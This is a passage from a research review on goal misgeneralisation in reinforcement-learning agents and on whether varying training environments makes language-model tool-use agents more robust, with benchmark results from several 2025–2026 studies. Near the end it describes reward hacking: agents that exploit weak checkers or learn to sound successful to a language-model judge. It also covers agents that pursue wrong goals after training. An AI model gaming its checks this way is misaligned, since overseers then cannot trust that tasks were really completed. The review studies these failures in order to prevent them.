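Regret-based selection failed in several situations:

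- Without exact regret, the program used an estimate similar to MaxMC, based on the agent's best return so far. In the key game, the agent rarely did well by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimate missed the levels that mattered. ACCEL then did worse than random sampling.
- When no training level was distinguishing and the edits couldn't create one, there was nothing for the program to select. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere succeeded even then.
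- Some agents that did well overall still failed when the cheese was in particular places.

Selecting levels for low return instead of high regret didn't solve the problem. In the corner game, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable under most settings, and the agents didn't learn to play even ordinary levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test Rutherford and colleagues' learnability score, $p(1-p)$, which might not work well either. If the mouse never finds cheese outside the corner, its success rate $p$ on those levels is 0, so their score is also 0.

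### Is broad enough training the answer?

Every failure in these games disappeared once training included the right variation. Moving the coin during training fixed the failure in CoinRun, and longer episodes fixed the shield problem. Random variation also takes little effort to add, because a program can vary dozens of features at once without anyone listing the combinations. An optimist could conclude that the agents failed only because their designers had deliberately kept something constant.

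But those designers knew what they had kept constant. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they already suspected that its position mattered, while their 100,000 levels varied in features that didn't separate the goals. Shah and colleagues note that many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training set. They imagine an assistant trained before the pandemic, when few designers would have thought to include one in training. It learned to book restaurant tables whenever Alice wanted to see friends, and kept doing so during the pandemic, when she wanted video calls.

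An automatic search can find separating environments that the designer overlooked, but only if the simulator can produce them. ACCEL could move the cheese because a programmer had written an edit for this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the search also needs the correct reward in the unusual environments it finds. A program could generate a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, but someone would still have to decide which one earns the reward.

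Pooling more data may not remove the ambiguity either. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such failures to robot datasets that combine many smaller collections, each with little variety and very different from the others. Suppose one laboratory always films from the left while its robot opens drawers, and another always films from the right while its robot stacks cups. A policy trained on both could choose the task by the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Adding a third laboratory with its own fixed camera and task would increase the total variety without removing this shortcut. The shortcut would disappear if each laboratory varied its camera angle.

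Making an agent more capable won't necessarily correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of the world. If the agent scores outcomes incorrectly, improving its predictions makes it better at reaching the wrong outcome. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are more hopeful, because a more capable program should also be better at finding the levels where an agent's goal is wrong. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether developers use the extra capability for that search.

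No one yet knows how common the problem is outside examples built to show it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning exploited hidden correlations in their environments even when the reward was correctly designed, and that these habits carried over to new tasks. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares more than 100 ways of training an agent, testing each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It aims to predict from the training history which goal an agent will pursue, which could help designers decide what to vary before they have seen a failure.

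Other proposals don't require rewards from the separating environments. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on levels with moved coins, without any reward information from them, though it still needed access to those levels. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the data and asking a person whenever they disagree. If one model heads for the coin and another for the wall, moving the coin reveals the ambiguity. But if all the models learn "go right" because it is easier to learn, they will agree and the system won't ask a person.

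## Does varying the environment help language-model agents?

A language-model agent that books hotels or issues refunds also acts in an environment, one made of text and code. Since 2025, developers have generated thousands of such environments to train these agents. More variety seems to help, but the evidence is much more limited than in robotics. Most of it comes from recent preprints, and nearly all the tests take place in simulated apps.

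### What the environment consists of

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, write a task as

$$T = (x,\; v,\; \mathrm{Db}^0,\; \pi^*)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, such as "buy a red mug", and $\mathrm{Db}^0$ is the starting database, which must contain at least a red mug and the customer's account. The checker $v$ is a program that inspects the database afterwards and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The solution $\pi^*$ is a program that completes the task, which proves that the task is possible.

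The agent receives the instruction and can look up the available tools. Each tool is a function with a name, a description and a list of parameters. The agent might search for mugs, read the reply and place an order. If it leaves out the delivery address, it gets an error message. The checker's result can serve as the reward.

A language model writes all these parts, so some tasks are broken. Szot and colleagues keep a task only if the checker rejects the untouched database and accepts the database after the solution program has run. This removes checkers that accept everything, but a checker that wrongly accepts a blue mug still passes both tests.

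### AgentRobustBench: domain randomization for tools

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply the robotics terms to tool use. Noisy text stands in for sensor noise, failed calls for actuator faults, and distractor tools for clutter. The team took 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, producing 3,522 variants. Each kind of alteration matches a bug report from real agent software or a published finding.

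| Part altered | Kinds | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typos in the request, or a reworded request, tool description or parameter description |
| Action | 6 | An extra tool, usually with the correct tool's name but missing or wrong details |
| Reward | 6 | Tool names and advertised costs or response times that make the right choice less obvious |
| Transition | 6 | The first call fails, for example with a timeout, a server error or a garbled reply |

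The "reward" alterations change the labels on the tools, and some of the resulting failures are less serious than they sound. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The model calls `country_info.capital`, which was correct in the original task, but the altered task accepts only a new tool called `cou_info.cap`, even though few users would mind which one the model chose.

To test whether training on altered tasks helps, Zhou and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, and an existing training method called ToolRL. For each example, the model attempts a tool call four times and earns reward for the right format, tool and parameters. They kept the code and settings but replaced the roughly 4,000 clean examples with altered ones, spread evenly over the observation, action and reward types. They left out failed calls because the examples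 are fixed text and no tool runs. They also made a training set that was half clean and half altered.

The table shows the percentage of correct tool calls.

| Model | Clean | Noisy text | Distractor tools | Misleading labels | Failed calls | All altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before this training | 61 | 59 | 41 | 16 | 37 | 39 |
| Trained on clean examples | 64 | 62 | 50 | 19 | 32 | 40 |
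| Trained on half clean, half altered | 66 | 61 | 51 | 29 | 43 | 46 |
| Trained on altered examples only | 64 | 63 | 50 | 31 | 41 | 46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 71 | 61 | 28 | 50 | 53 |
| o4-mini | 71 | 66 | 55 | 38 | 43 | 50 |

Replacing clean training examples with altered ones raised accuracy on altered tasks by about six percentage points, with no measurable loss on clean tasks. Most of the gain came from tasks with misleading labels or failed calls. Accuracy on tasks with distractor tools hardly changed, even though the altered training examples included such tools.

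The improvement on failed calls is more surprising, because training never included any. Zhou and colleagues report that the model trained only on altered examples closed about 27% of the gap between the clean-trained model's performance on clean tasks and its performance when calls failed. They attribute this to persistence. Over 1,194 tests, the model gave up without making another call about 240 times, down from 380, while wrong calls rose only from 428 to about 462.

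But the original model already recovered from 37% of failed calls, and training on clean examples reduced this to 32%. About half of the apparent gain therefore comes from avoiding the damage done by clean training. The drop from clean tasks to failed calls hardly changed. It was 23.7 points before any of this training and 23.1 after training on altered examples.

A separate experiment gives better evidence of transfer. Zhou and colleagues trained two models on equally large sets of altered examples, only one of which included misleading labels. Accuracy on misleading labels was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training on only the other alterations, and 30.3% when training included misleading labels. Training on the other alterations alone therefore produced more than a third of the improvement seen when misleading labels were included. Training on misleading labels still helped most,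 just as KataGo improved most at handling rings of stones when it trained on them.

Retrying also isn't always the right response to an error. The benchmark gives full credit for retrying after an authentication error, but in practice such an error often recurs until someone fixes the credentials. When a timeout could recur up to three times, recovery fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

Larger models weren't reliably better at recovering from failed calls. Qwen3 recovered from 38% of them with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 14 billion and 38% with 32 billion. The only closed model in the comparison was o4-mini, which dates from 2025, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would do. Zhou and colleagues trained only the three-billion-parameter model on altered tasks, and say the effect on larger models is unknown.

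### Training in thousands of synthetic environments

AgentRobustBench alters existing tasks, but most other recent work generates new tools and databases. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) generated 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. To create a trip-planning task, for example, an agent fills a database with hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes tools for looking them up. It writes a simple task with a solution and a checker, then makes the task harder step by step. The final version has rules such as a meal budget that depends on the price of the hotel, so a trip that satisfies every rule is hard to find, though easy to check.

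The solution can use only the tools, so it can't read the answer from the database. The developers also discarded any task that their model failed in all 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved scores on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments weren't in the training set. A related model, trained by reinforcement learning only on search and coding, showed no such improvement. The kind of environment evidently mattered, but the report doesn't compare training on more and fewer environments.

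*Agent-World* (2026) does make that comparison. As the number of training environments rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four benchmark domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 environments. About half of that increase came from one web-search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. As with the kitchens, measuring how much of the gain came from variety would require training sets of equal size.

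*EnvFactory* (2026) compares 50, 75 and 85 environments and reports a smaller gain from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75, possibly because the later environments overlap. But the last step added only 10 environments, while the first added 25, so we would expect a smaller gain even without overlap.

### Comparisons that hold the number of tasks constant

*ScaleEnv* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on 2, 4, 8 or 16 domains, such as pet care and job seeking, always with 1,024 tasks. It tested the models in other domains, including airlines and food delivery. The chance of solving a task at least once in four attempts rose steadily with the number of domains and hadn't levelled off at 16.

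This is good evidence that variety helps when the number of tasks is fixed. The researchers also conclude that variety matters more than the number of tasks, but this experiment can't show that because it never changed the number. Their other results suggest that a few domains provide much of the benefit. On one benchmark, the average success rate was 9.8% before training, 13.3% and 13.8% after training on two different sets of four domains, and 15.0% for their main model, which was trained on 16 domains. The researchers describe the two sets as non-overlapping, but both include job seeking.

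These agents improve with only a few domains, whereas Raventós and colleagues' transformer needed thousands of regression tasks before it learned a general method. Presumably the agents need fewer because their language models already learned concepts such as orders and refunds in pretraining.

In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 373 working tools, ranging from general search to biology and finance. A language model ran some of the tools, then wrote a question whose answer followed from their output, so every task was solvable. After training on these tasks, an eight-billion-parameter model gained 22 points on average across nine benchmarks outside its training distribution. They report that adding variety consistently helped more than adding tasks, even when the more varied set had a quarter as much data. After a similar amount of training on search-and-browse tasks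 alone, the model did well on tasks of that kind but improved little or got worse on others.

Szot and colleagues' study is the most thorough. They generated 64 apps with 10,472 functions between them and trained 849 models on different selections of tasks. The number of tasks is

$$N = A \cdot T \cdot S$$

where $A$ is the number of apps, $T$ the number of instructions per app, and $S$ the number of starting databases per instruction. They also varied $D$, the amount of irrelevant data in each database.

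For a nine-billion-parameter model, 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, but 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. The Tsinghua team found the same pattern with real rooms. Giving each instruction one starting database worked best with few tasks, but reusing each instruction with four databases worked best beyond 4,096 tasks.

Szot and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

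$$\hat P = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A\,S\,D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

The score $\hat P$ runs from 0 for the untrained model to 1 for the best result observed, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and the remaining constants come from the data. The left-hand factor is the maximum score the agent can reach, and the right-hand factor is the share of that maximum it does reach. If they are 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 0.48, and writing more instructions for the same apps could not raise it above 0.6.

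The formula, fitted to the smaller training runs, predicted the largest quarter of runs with an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. The mix of data clearly matters. But the formula treats doubling the number of apps as equivalent to doubling the irrelevant data, so its accuracy doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from having more kinds of tool.

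The average success rates below, from three outside benchmarks, show the size of the effect. Both training sets have 32,768 tasks. The less varied set has 32 apps and one database per instruction, while the more varied set has 64 apps and four databases per instruction, with twice as much data in each database.

| Model size | Before training | Less varied set | More varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
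| 4 billion parameters | 33.1% | 51.5% | 55.4% |
| 9 billion | 45.8% | 58.2% | 60.5% |
| 27 billion | 65.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% |

The better mix helped at every model size, but by only 1.4 points for the largest model. About four fifths of the total improvement came from training on the less varied set, though that set still had 32 apps. These models learned by copying another model's successful attempts, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning. Szot and colleagues say their formula may not apply to other data pipelines or training methods.

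### Problems with generated environments

The same model often writes the apps, the tasks and the checkers, so all three may reflect its biases. If every generated shop listed the correct product first, an agent could learn to buy the first item no matter how many shops it trained in, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

Tests from the same generator as the training environments can hide such habits. Szot and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model improved from 20% to 68% on new apps from their own generator, but by only about six points on the outside benchmarks. The model had more room to improve on the new apps, but the difference is still a reason for caution about studies such as *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), which reports steady gains on a synthesized test set as the number of environments grows from 240 to 969.

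Generated environments also contain errors, so a large number of them doesn't guarantee useful variety. In *ScaleEnv*, the average gain on three test domains fell from 8.4 points to 2.4 when the researchers skipped the step that runs the tools and repairs any failures. Only 32% of the recorded attempts in *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which has 64,888 environments, passed a validity filter.

An agent can exploit a weak checker, as other agents have exploited errors in simulated physics. If the task is to buy a red mug and the checker only looks for a red mug among the orders, an agent that also buys ten lamps still earns full reward. A language-model judge can make this worse, because the agent may learn to sound successful. In *ScaleEnv*, the average success rate was 38.5% with a rule-based checker and 36.5% with a language-model judge. The paper attributes the gap to reward hacking, but a difference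 that small could have other causes. For coding tasks, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a separate agent to look for faulty environments and checkers that a model could exploit.

### Why the evidence is thinner than in robotics

Several robotics teams have removed one kind of variation at a time and measured the effect on a physical robot. Szot and colleagues trained more models than any of those teams, but their outside benchmarks are also simulated. AgentRobustBench takes its failures from real bug reports, but it uses a program that inserts error messages in place of a real environment.

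In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models on tools simulated by a language model and found gains on several benchmarks, including some with real programming interfaces. They conclude only that the skills may transfer to some real environments.

Large laboratories have the most experience with this kind of training but rarely publish controlled comparisons. DeepSeek's report describes in unusual detail how its 1,827 environments were made, but readers outside the company can't tell from it whether 200 would have worked as well.
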